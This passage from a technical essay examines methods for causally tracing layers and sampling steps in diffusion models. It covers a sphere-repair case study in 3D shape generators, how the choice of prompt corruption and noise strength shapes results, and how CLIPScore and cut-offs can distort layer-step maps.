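| Same-size random noise | 1,200 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the content matters, since none of 2,800 changes of matching size repaired the sphere. It also narrows the location, since 20 of the 1,152 feature directions in one layer's output were enough for the repair.

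The same controls undermined a claim in the February preprint. Plattner and colleagues had noticed that the spectral entropy of the cross-attention output rose as the points moved towards failure and stayed flat when they patched in the clean state. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i, with p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

where σ_i is the size of pattern i, so H is high when many patterns have similar sizes. The preprint describes the link to the failure as causal. In the controls, however, removing the 20 strongest directions of D lowered H only from 1.639 to 1.613 and repaired every sphere, while keeping just the 20 largest patterns of the output lowered it further, to 1.582, and repaired none. The revised appendix calls H a correlate. The episode is a useful warning for tracing in general, because a quantity can follow both the failure and the rescue perfectly without causing either.

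### Putting the failing state into a healthy run

Plattner and colleagues also ran the whole scan in reverse, copying states from the failing run into the healthy one. The healthy sphere stayed whole when they copied in the failing cross-attention output of block 4, with a chamfer distance of 0.0893, which is evidence that this output does not control the failure by itself. Copying in the failing cross-attention output at any other block or step did not break the sphere either.

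| State at block 4, step 1 | Clean state repairs the failing run | Failing state breaks the healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Running state entering the block | Yes | No |
| Cross-attention output | Yes | No |
| Running state leaving the block | Yes | Yes |
| All other states tested | No | No |

They attribute the asymmetry to the seven steps that follow, which still read the healthy points and so could correct the run after one damaged output. The third row of the table is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When the experimenters copied in the failing state as it left block 4, the same seven healthy steps followed, but the sphere still broke.

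A simpler reading fits all four rows. The state leaving block 4 combines the state that entered it with what the block has added. If the sphere breaks only when both the entering state and the cross-attention output are damaged, then a clean version of either one is enough to repair a failing run, and a failing version of only one doesn't break a healthy run. The leaving state contains both, so a clean copy of it repairs a failing run and a failing copy breaks a healthy one. This is the OR gate from the discussion of steps, with two parts of one block in place of two halves of a run. Copying the failing entering state and the failing cross-attention output into a healthy run together would test this reading.

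The reverse scan found a few states inside blocks that could break a healthy sphere, again on the feed-forward path of blocks 0 and 31. The last block's feed-forward output enters the running state just before the network predicts the noise, so copying it is probably close to copying the prediction.

### The effective patch comes before the split

The patch works at step 1, but the latents of runs with different outcomes don't visibly separate until step 2. Plattner and colleagues generated 1,000 shapes from the same points with different starting noise, and plotted the latents along the two directions in which the finished ones varied most. Runs that would end as spheres still lay close to those that would end in pieces after the first step, and separated from them at the second.

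Two other measurements agree. The landscape between one run of each kind, calculated with the method of Raya and Ambrogioni, had a single valley that split in two at about t = 5, the latent after two steps. A statistical test also found more than one peak in the distribution of latents from t = 5 onwards. The timing is approximate because the landscape comes from a single pair of runs and a two-dimensional plot can hide an earlier separation in other dimensions.

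The order makes sense if the patch moves the latent just across the boundary between the two outcomes and the following steps widen the gap. Those steps all still read the failing points, but the sphere stays whole. Someone who looked only at the latents would have placed the decision one step too late.

The 1,000 runs at ρ = 0.4 ended in both outcomes, but all 100 starting noises in the control experiments, also at ρ = 0.4, gave broken shapes. The two experiments probably differed in their point clouds or in some other setting, so the timing may not apply exactly to the runs used to make the map.

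A large enough intervention can also reverse the outcome long after the runs split at step 2. At block 4, copying the whole running state reconnected the shape at every step from 2 to 6 and failed only at steps 7 and 8. This doesn't mean that the points still matter at step 6, because by then the copied state includes the healthy run's partly formed sphere.

Random noise can't do this. Plattner and colleagues added noise to the latent at each of the eight steps, at two strengths and with six seeds, and none of the 96 runs produced a sphere. They say that noise has almost no effect at the split, citing step 5, where even strong noise left about 143 pieces instead of 145. But the appendix on this experiment counts steps upwards from 0, the noisiest, so its step 5 is the sixth of eight. The split is at t = 5 counting downwards, which is around the second or third step. Strong noise there reduced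 the average to 102 and 130 pieces. That still didn't produce a sphere, but it shows that noise disturbed the runs more at the split than the paper says.

### One state in a hundred steps

Make-A-Shape is a stricter test of a single-step patch because it takes 100 sampling steps. Its core has only eight cross-attention layers. Plattner and colleagues gave it 1,200 points on the sphere and again found an effective cross-attention output early in denoising, at block 4 in the first step (t = 99). They report the same map with both samplers.

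One step is a hundredth of the run here, compared with an eighth in WaLa. A clean state at a single step can therefore be enough even in a long run, which is encouraging for layer-step maps of image models with 50 steps. However, this failure lies close to a split that magnifies small shifts, and shifts in a colour or a texture may not be magnified in this way.

Rescues are also harder to interpret in Make-A-Shape. At ρ = 0.5, the setting used for its controls, 25 of 100 starting noises gave a whole sphere without any repair. Plattner and colleagues again edited the cross-attention output by keeping only its largest patterns, but this time they judged success only by the number of pieces.

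| Patterns kept, largest first | Single-piece outputs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 5 | 99 |
| 10 | 99 |
| 20 | 61 |
| 50 | 25 |
| All (no change) | 25 |

The five largest patterns evidently carry what the model needs from the points, and the smaller ones carry the damage. Deleting nearly the whole output in Make-A-Shape left only 8 of 100 shapes in one piece, fewer than with no intervention, whereas deleting the output in WaLa had reconnected the shape. Both models have an effective patch at a similar place and the same time, but WaLa has many other routes for the same information and Make-A-Shape has few. Deletion alone would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of layer.

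### A place and time sufficient for rescue

The map shows that a clean cross-attention output at block 4 and step 1 is enough to save the sphere, even when everything else is still computed from the failing points. The reverse test rules out that output as the sole cause of the failure, which can be traced further back to how unevenly the points lie. Plattner and colleagues measured crowding with a formula that rises as points get closer together. In the runs with 400 points, none of 675 broke when crowding was less than 1 per cent above that of evenly spaced points, while 762 of 765 broke when it was more than 20 per cent above.

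Block 4 is not the only place where an intervention at step 1 works, either. PowerRemap, the repair method that came out of the study, needs no healthy run. It shrinks the smaller patterns in a layer's output relative to the largest:

σ_new = σ_max · (σ / σ_max)^γ

With γ = 100, the value used for WaLa, a pattern 90 per cent as large as the largest one almost disappears. Plattner and colleagues applied this intervention to every cross-attention and feed-forward output at every step, again 512 cells, and four of them reconnected the sphere. Three were at step 1: the cross-attention outputs of blocks 3 and 4, and the feed-forward output of block 0. The fourth, at step 8, gave a poorer shape. The two interventions therefore agree closely on the step but less closely on the layer.

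PowerRemap also gives some evidence from shapes other than spheres. Applied at the cell found by tracing, it reconnected 910 of 926 failing household objects and 344 of 352 failing jet-engine brackets in WaLa. That would be unlikely if the location were specific to one arrangement of points. But an output only had to be in one piece to count as a success, and misshapen spheres had met the same criterion. On the sphere itself, six PowerRemap repairs also passed the distance check.

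The timing agrees with the layout experiments in image models by Tinaz and colleagues and by Li and Ye, in which interventions worked best at the start. WaLa's first step, an eighth of the run, falls inside the early period that both found. The agreement is plausible because whether a surface holds together is a coarse property of the whole shape, much like layout. The map doesn't cover texture or style, which responded later in image models and which counting pieces can't detect.

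The map may not be as empty for text-conditioned models either. A surface is either whole or in about 140 pieces, with little in between, so a patch that doesn't move the output across that boundary appears to do nothing. Style can return gradually, so a map of style might show small effects in many cells. Text also constrains the output less than points do. A prompt for a vase allows many layouts, while 400 points on a sphere nearly determine the surface.

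The location in early cross-attention has a parallel in text-to-image generation. In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang studied a transformer with six layers and 36 cross-attention heads on about 1,000 synthetic prompts. They found that two heads in the first two layers turn a word for a spatial relation into a directional pattern in the image. Zeroing one of these heads lowered spatial accuracy from 84 to 35 per cent. A model this small would suit a complete map from text to layout, since restoring each head at each of 20 sampling steps would take 720 images per prompt and seed.

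## How does the way the prompt is corrupted change the answer?

Restoring a layer can only bring back what the corruption removed, so the choice of corruption affects which layers a trace can find. It also affects how far the corrupted picture drifts from the clean one, and therefore how well a clean state fits when the experimenter copies it in at a late step. In language models, changing the corruption changes which layers look important. Basu and colleagues used noise as the corruption in all their traces of Stable Diffusion, so it is unknown whether replacing a word with another would have given the same layers.

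### Four kinds of damage

The table compares four corruptions of the caption "photo of a vase in a room".

| Corruption | What the run loses | Familiar from training? | What a recovery means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the vector for "vase" | The vase, and perhaps more | Probably not | The clean states bring back the vase, or they undo some other disturbance from the noise |
| Noise in place of the whole caption | Vase, room and photographic look | No | The clean states can supply the content without usable text in the layers that received noise |
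| Another prompt, "photo of a bottle in a room" | Only what distinguishes a vase from a bottle | Yes | The clean states carry that difference |
| An empty prompt | Everything the caption specified | Yes, if training included it for guidance | The clean states bring back something from the caption, which may be only the room |

Noise on one word can also weaken the influence of other words in the prompt. Each image position's cross-attention weights sum to one, so if the noise makes the key for "vase" unusually large, some positions will attend almost entirely to "vase" and barely to the words that describe the room.

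Corruption can also do less damage if the experimenter adds the noise after the text encoder has run, because the end-of-text vectors still contain information about the vase. Yi and colleagues found that those vectors influence the image more than the word vectors do. Noise added before the encoder runs also affects the end-of-text vectors. Basu and colleagues write of corrupting the "word embedding", which suggests that they add noise to the encoder's input, but they don't specify this for the U-Net experiments. Noise added after encoding could miss more information in DeepFloyd, because its encoder reads the prompt in both directions. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that, in DeepFloyd, words after the subject carry essential information about the attribute.

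Replacing the prompt with a different one changes only the information that differs between the two. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that would process any political leader. Similarly, replacing "a blue car" with "a red car" tests which layers carry the particular colour, while replacing it with "a car" tests which carry the fact that the prompt names a colour. Neither replacement would find a layer that draws cars of every colour equally well.

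The empty prompt is familiar because the null token that Ho and Salimans use in training is, in text-to-image models, the encoding of an empty string, as *DiG-IN* (2023) describes. But using it as the corruption has a side effect. The conditional and unconditional predictions become identical, and guidance drops out:

(1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, ∅) − w · ε_θ(z_t, ∅) = ε_θ(z_t, ∅)

where ∅ is the empty prompt. The corrupted run therefore loses both the caption and the amplification. The restored run gets guidance back only if the experimenter copies the clean state into the conditional pass alone.

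Replacing the whole caption with noise may have much the same effect as using an empty prompt. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) argues that a prediction made with a condition chosen independently of the image can replace the unconditional prediction, since such a condition contains no information about the image. The condition can be a random class label, random text tokens or Gaussian noise, though the paper slightly prefers real conditions because they are closer to the training data. However, this argument applies to an ideal predictor, and a real network may still draw what a random caption describes.

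### What changed in language models

The best evidence that the type of corruption matters comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran the same traces twice, once adding Gaussian noise to the key words and once replacing them with similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". For facts in GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had reported one, but with replaced words the peak barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

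Another of Zhang and Nanda's experiments suggests a reason. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One group of attention heads helps later heads avoid the repeated name, and the later heads copy the other name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name and then restored the first group. The normalised recovery was 1.04 when they had replaced the name with another word, but only 0.49 when they had added noise. The later heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but under noise they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. The noise had apparently disturbed other inputs to these heads too, so restoring the first group was not enough.

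They call this evidence tentative. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. In GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, while the two corruptions gave nearly the same result for multiplication. So no fixed factor can correct a trace done with noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then still ordinary text. This is reasonable for diffusion models too, since their training normally adds noise to the image but not to the text. The size of the difference between the two methods may differ in diffusion models, however, because Zhang and Nanda tested only language models of up to 6 billion parameters.

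Replacing words is also easier in a U-Net than in a text encoder. Zhang and Nanda needed replacements with the same number of tokens, so that each clean state had a matching position in the corrupted run. A U-Net's states correspond to positions in the image, so they still match if "Van Gogh" and "Monet" have different numbers of tokens.

### Noise in place of the whole caption

In a harsher test, reported in an appendix, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption embedding with Gaussian noise in every cross-attention layer after the layer they restored. Restoring the residual block down-blocks.1.resnets.1 still brought objects back, as it had when only the object's word was corrupted, but restoring randomly chosen non-causal layers did not. They show example images but report no scores.

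They conclude that certain states can bypass the text completely. This holds for the layers that received noise, about 13 of the 16 cross-attention layers. But the restored state is copied from a run with the intact caption, so the caption still affects the image through that state.

The effect of restoring the block at the first sampling step depends on what text the three earlier cross-attention layers received, which the paper doesn't specify. If they received the intact caption, copying the clean state changes nothing at the first step and afterwards adds only information from the clean run's picture, as with the U-Net's first self-attention layer. If they received a damaged caption, the clean state could contribute information from the text at the first step.

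The comparison with non-causal layers also has a weakness. The noise starts after the restored layer, so restoring an earlier layer means adding noise to more cross-attention layers. A fair comparison would add noise to the same 13 layers each time and change only which layer is restored.

The result has two possible explanations. The layer may store the object, as Basu and colleagues propose, so that its clean state represents "vase" in a form that later layers can use to draw a vase in any picture. Or the clean state may contain a rough version of the picture from the clean run, which the experimenter copies in again at every step. Three controls would help distinguish these explanations. They work best when only the word "vase" is corrupted, so that the caption still specifies a room.

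| Control | If the state carries the object | If the state carries the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from a run with the same caption but different starting noise | The vase returns in the corrupted run's own layout | The vase returns where the source image has it |
| Copy at the early steps only | The vase can return, even from the first step | The vase returns only if copying continues as the picture forms |
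| Copy from a run for "a dog in a forest" | A dog appears in the room | The dog brings its forest with it |

If copying the clean state succeeded at the first step, the result would be especially informative, because no picture exists yet and the clean state differs from the corrupted one only through the text. A failure there would be less informative, since copying at one step may have too little effect. If a state from the unrelated dog run raised the score for the vase, the copying would be repairing general damage from the noise rather than carrying information about vases.

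The appendix reports none of these controls. The closest existing evidence is the exchange of self-attention keys and values by He and colleagues, which transferred the other image's layout almost exactly. This favours the picture explanation for self-attention, though a residual block could behave differently.

### When the clean state no longer fits

By a late step, the corrupted run has formed a different picture, perhaps with a table where the clean run has the vase. When the vase features are copied in, the shortcuts and the other layers still carry features for the table. The network has probably never had to combine two such pictures, so the vase may fail to appear even if the layer would normally help to draw one.

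A weak late effect therefore has at least three possible causes. The layer may do little at that step, too few steps may remain for the change to spread, or the restored clean state may not fit the rest of the corrupted network. The third cause is a hypothesis that has not been measured in image models. The closest comparison is Zhang and Nanda's recovery of 0.49, where the same restoration worked less well because noise had disturbed the rest of the network.

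The problem becomes clearer when one splits the difference between the two states. Write a_t(z, c) for the layer's state at timestep t, given the latent z and the text c. With c′ as the damaged prompt, the difference is

a_t(z_clean, c) − a_t(z_corr, c′) = [a_t(z_clean, c) − a_t(z_corr, c)] + [a_t(z_corr, c) − a_t(z_corr, c′)]

The first bracket is the effect of a different picture, and the second is the effect of a different prompt. The first bracket is zero at the first sampling step and grows as the pictures diverge. Ordinary tracing copies both effects together.

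An experimenter could isolate the prompt's contribution by running the network a second time at each chosen step, on the restored run's current latent but with the intact prompt, and copying the layer's state from that pass. The copied state would match the restored run's latent and contain nothing from the clean run's image. This roughly doubles the computation at those steps. If late effects were larger than when the state is copied from the clean run, the mismatch between that state and the restored run's latent had been reducing them, whereas smaller effects would mean that image information from the clean run had been producing them.

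Another option is to corrupt the prompt only from a late step onward and restore the layer during those same steps. The images from the clean and corrupted runs can't have diverged much when the restoration begins, but there may be little left to recover. Yi and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 suggest that corruption starting after 40 per cent of the steps can remove only about 4 per cent of the prompt's effect on CLIPScore, which is too little to compare layers reliably.

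How soon the clean states stop fitting the corrupted run depends on the corruption. Removing "in the style of Van Gogh" from a prompt for a house may leave the house where it was, so even late clean states could fit fairly well, but an empty prompt can lead to a different scene. Two studies of the same layer could therefore disagree about its effects at late timesteps only because one corrupted a single word and the other removed the whole prompt. Measuring the distance between the clean and corrupted latents at each step would show when this is likely to matter, and the experimenter already has both latents.

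### The strength of the noise

Weak noise leaves the object in the image, so the layers have nothing to restore, while strong noise may make the network behave in ways it never does on a real prompt. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, results in language models are very sensitive to the strength of the noise, and a model can still give the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than that used by Meng and colleagues.

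A calculation shows how a word can survive heavy noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the word vectors. In an idealised case, the damaged vector's correlation with the original is then

1/√(1 + 3²) ≈ 0.32

Even at this seemingly low correlation, the damaged vector in principle still identifies the word clearly. The encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses 768 numbers per word, and unrelated random vectors of that length have correlations of only about ±0.04. Whether the encoder can use what remains has to be tested.

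Basu and colleagues don't state their noise strength, which makes their corrupted runs hard to reproduce. It would be sensible to increase the noise until the object disappears in nearly every draw while the rest of the scene remains, then repeat the trace at a somewhat higher strength. A layer that looks causal at only one of the two strengths would be a poor candidate for storing the object.

### One draw or a new one at every step

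Corrupting the prompt takes only one draw of noise when a language model predicts one word. A diffusion model runs over many sampling steps, so the experimenter can keep the same noise throughout or draw new noise at each step. Basu and colleagues don't say which they did. Noise added before the text encoder would normally stay fixed, because the encoder runs only once. In the whole-caption test, they could have drawn new noise for each step, and even for each cross-attention layer.

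Noise that stays fixed across denoising steps resembles a strange word in the prompt, and it can push the picture in the same direction at every step. New noise at each step pushes in different directions, so the pushes partly cancel. If the pushes are small, equal in size and simply add up, 50 in the same direction shift the picture by 50 times the size of one push, while 50 in random directions shift it by about √50, or 7, times that size. The effect of losing the original word doesn't cancel, so new noise at every step should act more like deleting the word.

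Keeping the noise added to the prompt fixed across denoising steps could produce a different layer-step map than changing it at each step, even at the same noise strength. Fixed noise may lead the corrupted run to settle on a specific wrong image, which clean states restored at late steps don't fit. If the noise changes, the run may stay closer to what the model would draw without the corrupted word. Existing methods are enough to compare the two in a diffusion model.

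In either case, the corrupted and restored runs need the same noise at each step, or the indirect effect will include the difference between two random draws. Averaging over several draws also matters, because a single fixed draw may happen to resemble another word.

### Restoring, damaging, or neither

The other choice is whether to restore clean activations in the corrupted run or damage activations in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Damaging either one stops the circuit from producing "Prize".

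Restoring clean states tends to reveal where the needed information has already come together, while damaging a clean run reveals more of the path that led there. In a diffusion model, that path includes earlier sampling steps. A clean state at step 30 depends on every layer's work in the previous 29 steps, and restoring it doesn't show which of those layers mattered. Damaging has a similar problem when whole states are copied, because a late corrupted state carries part of the wrong image into the clean run.

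With two ordinary prompts, copying one state can test both sufficiency and necessity. If the experimenter copies a state from the vase run into the bottle run, the score for "vase" measures what the copy produces and the score for "bottle" measures what it removes. If the bottle disappears and no vase replaces it, the original state was necessary for the bottle, but the copied state wasn't sufficient for the vase. Corrupting the prompt with noise doesn't allow both tests, because there is no second object to score.

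Image studies have both restored parts of a corrupted run and damaged parts of a clean one, but in different designs. Basu and colleagues restored layers in a run corrupted with noise. LocoGen, the method in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, damages a clean run by giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt. The same paper also reports restoration results for several models.

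| Model | Restoring one layer at a time | Another prompt in a few cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Causal layers throughout the U-Net | Two layers control each attribute, starting at layer 6 for objects and facts and layer 8 for style |
| SDXL | About 5 per cent of layers causal | Three layers from layer 45 control style and facts; five from layer 15 control objects |
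| DeepFloyd | No strong causal layer | The location depends on the prompt: layer 6 for the British monarch, layer 12 for the US president |

Five people checked 132 pairs of images and confirmed LocoGen's changes in 92.6 per cent of cases, so the layers it finds affect the attributes. But the table can't isolate the effect of direction, because the designs also differ in the corruption and in the part of the network they change.

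An experimenter could isolate the effect of direction by keeping the prompts, layers and steps the same and copying states both ways, as Plattner and colleagues did in a 3D model. Adding noise as a second corruption would show whether the choice of corruption matters as much in diffusion models as in language models. Testing the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with five bands of steps, two directions and two corruptions would take 320 images for each combination of prompt pair and seed.

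*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) generates images from uncorrupted prompts and looks for the layers where the relevant words contribute most through attention. This avoids the problems of noise and poorly fitting states, but a large contribution doesn't prove an effect, as Kim's attention measurements in SDXL showed.

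## How do the score and the threshold change the answer?

An indirect effect is a difference between two scores, so a layer can seem to do nothing at a step only because the score doesn't measure what the layer changed. The tracing studies of Stable Diffusion used CLIPScore, which measures overall content fairly well but is poor at measuring position, number and the pairing of colours with objects. They then applied a cut-off to decide which layers were causal, and a small change in a cut-off can change which layers and steps a study reports.

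### From a similarity to a list of causal layers

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. Its developers trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score for judging captions of photographs:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

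Here c is the caption's vector, v is the image's vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The observed cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Other papers leave the factor out or multiply the cosine by 100, so the same image can score 0.28, 28 or 0.70. The scores that Basu and colleagues report, between 0.21 and 0.29, look like unscaled cosines.

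They define the effect of restoring a layer as

effect = |CLIPScore(restored image, caption) − CLIPScore(corrupted image, caption)|

The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so they drop its score and rank the layers by the restored image's score. This keeps the layers in the same order as long as restoring a layer never makes the image worse. A layer that makes it worse has a positive effect under the formula but ranks at the bottom by the restored image's score.

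The restored score alone also doesn't show how much of the damage was repaired. If the clean image scores 0.30, a restored score of 0.25 means half the damage was repaired when the corrupted image scored 0.20, but none when it already scored 0.25. A corrupted image can score high because even an empty room matches part of "photo of a vase in a room".

Basu and colleagues set the cut-off for each attribute using 10 prompts. People marked the layers whose restoration gave an image faithful to the caption, and the researchers kept the layers that passed on all 10 prompts. They then averaged each remaining layer's CLIPScore over the prompts and used the lowest average as the cut-off.

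The first part of this procedure is strict, because a layer that succeeds on 90 per cent of prompts has only a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten. The second part is lenient, because one weak layer among those that passed lowers the cut-off for all 70. The text doesn't give the resulting values, so readers can't tell which layers narrowly passed or failed.

### One layer, four bands and two cut-offs

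In this invented example, an experimenter restores one layer in each quarter of the run. The clean score is 0.30 and the corrupted score is 0.20.

| Steps restored | Restored score | Normalised effect | Causal with cut-off 0.24? | Causal with cut-off 0.22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.28 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Second quarter | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Third quarter | 0.23 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
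| Last quarter | 0.21 | 0.1 | No | No |

The layer works in the first half of the run with the higher cut-off and in the first three quarters with the lower one. A gap of 0.02 matters because CLIPScore tends to change little. When Basu and colleagues removed the styles of 50 artists from Stable Diffusion, the score for the artists' names fell only from 0.29 to 0.21.

The table also treats each score as exact. If scores instead vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, an average over n independent seeds has a standard error of 0.02/√n, and its 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way.

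| Seeds per band | Second quarter | Third quarter | Are the two quarters distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.19–0.27 | No |
| 4 | 0.23–0.27 | 0.21–0.25 | No |
| 16 | 0.24–0.26 | 0.22–0.24 | Yes |
| 64 | 0.245–0.255 | 0.225–0.235 | Yes |

With one seed per band, the third quarter would score higher than the second about a quarter of the time. Sixteen seeds are enough to separate the two bands, but the third quarter's range still reaches both cut-offs, so its label remains uncertain.

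Using the same starting noise in every band reduces the number of seeds needed to compare bands, because a seed that suits the caption raises all the scores together. If the scores in two bands have a correlation of 0.8, a fifth as many seeds give the same precision as independent noise would. Subtracting the corrupted score for the same seed can also benefit from the shared noise, unlike a fixed cut-off on the restored score, which is a second reason to keep the corrupted score.

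Averaging over captions also reduces random error, so Basu and colleagues' cut-offs are probably less certain than their layer averages. With the same assumed spread of 0.02, the standard error is 0.0015 for an average over their 168 object captions and 0.006 for an average over ten prompts.

Human ratings need a cut-off as well. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, people rated how much LocoGen had changed an attribute, from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). The success rate of 92.6 per cent counts every rating above 1 as a success.

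| Lowest rating that counts as success | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 81.1% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 39.4% | 59.2% |

Style and objects look equally easy to control at the most lenient cut-off, but at the strictest, LocoGen succeeds almost three times as often with objects as with style. LocoGen also uses a CLIPScore threshold to choose the smallest group of neighbouring layers to change. The finding that two layers control style in Stable Diffusion v1.5 therefore depends partly on that threshold, although the paper's plot shows that the score changes little beyond two layers.

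### What CLIPScore fails to register

CLIPScore is good at detecting when a caption names the wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on photographs that each had two captions, one of which had a single noun phrase swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". It scored the true caption higher 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This supports using it to trace objects, though tracing compares several images with one caption instead of two captions with one image.

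The results are weaker for other attributes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic scores with human ratings of 2,400 images generated by six systems, including Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model Basu and colleagues traced. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the score and the human ratings put the images in the same order and 0 means no relation.

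| What the prompt tests | CLIPScore | Best of the 12 scores | How the best score works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.77 | Answers questions about the image |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.52 | Learned from human preferences |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.73 | Learned from human preferences |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.37 | 0.53 | Answers questions about the image |
| Position in depth | 0.32 | 0.43 | Answers questions about the image |
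| Number | 0.22 | 0.53 | Answers questions about the image |

CLIPScore was not the best score in any category. But no score did well on position, so replacing CLIPScore with another general score would only partly solve the problem for layout. The correlations may not apply exactly to tracing, because they pool images from many prompts, while a trace compares images made for the same caption.

The low correlation for colour, 0.28, probably reflects errors in matching colours to objects more than errors in detecting colours. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes images in which two subjects had swapped colours but CLIPScore stayed high, because every object and colour in the prompt was present somewhere. Basu and colleagues used captions with one object and one colour, such as "a blue car", which make this error less likely, so their colour results may be more reliable than the correlation suggests.

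The score handles position poorly partly because of CLIP's text network. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that the caption's vector keeps 98 per cent of the words' signal about colour but only 52 per cent of their signal about spatial relations, and that a wider network didn't help. If "a vase left of a bowl" and "a vase right of a bowl" have nearly the same vector, the score will barely change when a restoration moves the vase. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) suggests that CLIP may also lose local information when it compresses the whole image into one vector.

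Some of the lost information is recoverable. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) compared photographs containing the same two kinds of object in opposite arrangements. The method located the image patches that best matched each object's name and compared the centres of those regions. Without additional training, it ranked the correct photograph above a reversed one an average of 87 per cent of the time for left and right, and 84 per cent for above and below. A similar score could work better than CLIPScore for tracing layout.

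In some cases CLIPScore disagrees with human preferences more often than it agrees. *Setting the Stage* (2025) looked at pairs of images for which people had a clear preference. CLIP ranked the preferred image higher in 41.6 per cent of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model, did so in 83.4 per cent.

### Other instruments

Each alternative detects something different, and each can distort a layer-step map in its own way.

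| Instrument | What it detects best | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Whether the named things are present | Position, number, which colour belongs to which object |
| Question-answering score | Named objects and attributes, one question at a time | Differences between good images |
| Object detector | Number, left and right, above and below | Depth, style, objects too damaged to recognise |
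| Attribute classifier | One chosen attribute, such as a cartoon style | Everything outside its categories |
| Text recognition | Letters in the image | Everything else |
| Similarity to the clean image | Layout and, with pixel comparisons, fine detail | A correct object in a new place |
| Human judgement | The attribute and any damage to the rest of the image | Small effects, unless many people rate many images |

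Kasaei and colleagues found that question-answering scores often cluster near their maximum. In a trace, this could make a partial recovery look complete and hide the difference between two early bands that both restore most of an object.

Detectors measure layout more directly. *SANEval* (2026) finds each object's bounding box and compares the centres, which works for "left of" but not for "behind". It scores number as 1 for the right count, 0.5 for a wrong count and 0 if the object is missing. If the caption asks for four vases, restoring one vase and restoring three both score 0.5.

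A pass-or-fail score hides even more of a gradual effect. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a version of GenEval that gives 1 if an image passes every check and 0 otherwise. A layer that repairs the colour but leaves the count wrong would appear to have no effect. The paper's text-recognition score is a fraction, so it can reflect a partly correct word, as did the score in Staniszewski and colleagues' experiments.

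Unlike CLIPScore, similarity to the clean image registers layout and detail. But it also rises when a late restoration merely copies in part of the clean image, and it falls when the restored vase appears on the other side of the room. It is still useful as a second measure. If similarity rises and the score for the vase does not, the restoration has probably copied the scene without the vase.

CLIP may be more useful for comparing two images than for comparing an image with text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP fails to match attributes with objects mainly when it compares an image with text. The similarity between the CLIP vectors of the restored and clean images might therefore reveal a swapped colour that CLIPScore does not detect.

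People can notice both an attribute and a ruined background, which none of the automatic scores does reliably. For example, Plattner and colleagues' misshapen spheres passed a test that only counted pieces. The drawback of using people is the time it takes, since five people spending ten seconds on each of the 350 images in a five-band map would need almost five hours in total.

### Why late steps can look inert

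Suppose a score adds up what a restoration recovers at two scales:

measured effect = w · (coarse recovery) + (1 − w) · (fine recovery)

where w is the weight that the score gives to coarse content. In an invented case, restoring a layer early recovers 0.8 of the coarse content and 0.1 of the detail. Restoring it late recovers none of the coarse content and 0.6 of the detail.

| Score | Early effect | Late effect |
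|---|---|---|
| Mostly coarse (w = 0.95) | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Balanced (w = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mostly fine (w = 0.05) | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The layer does the same thing in all three rows, but an experimenter would conclude from the first score that it has no effect at late steps, and from the last score that it acts mainly at those steps.

CLIPScore probably resembles the first row. The version that Hessel and colleagues used takes images at 224 × 224 pixels, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 normally produces 512 × 512, so each input pixel averages about five generated ones. Captions also rarely mention details such as the grain of a table or the direction of a dog's fur, so the score need not rise when a restoration recovers them.

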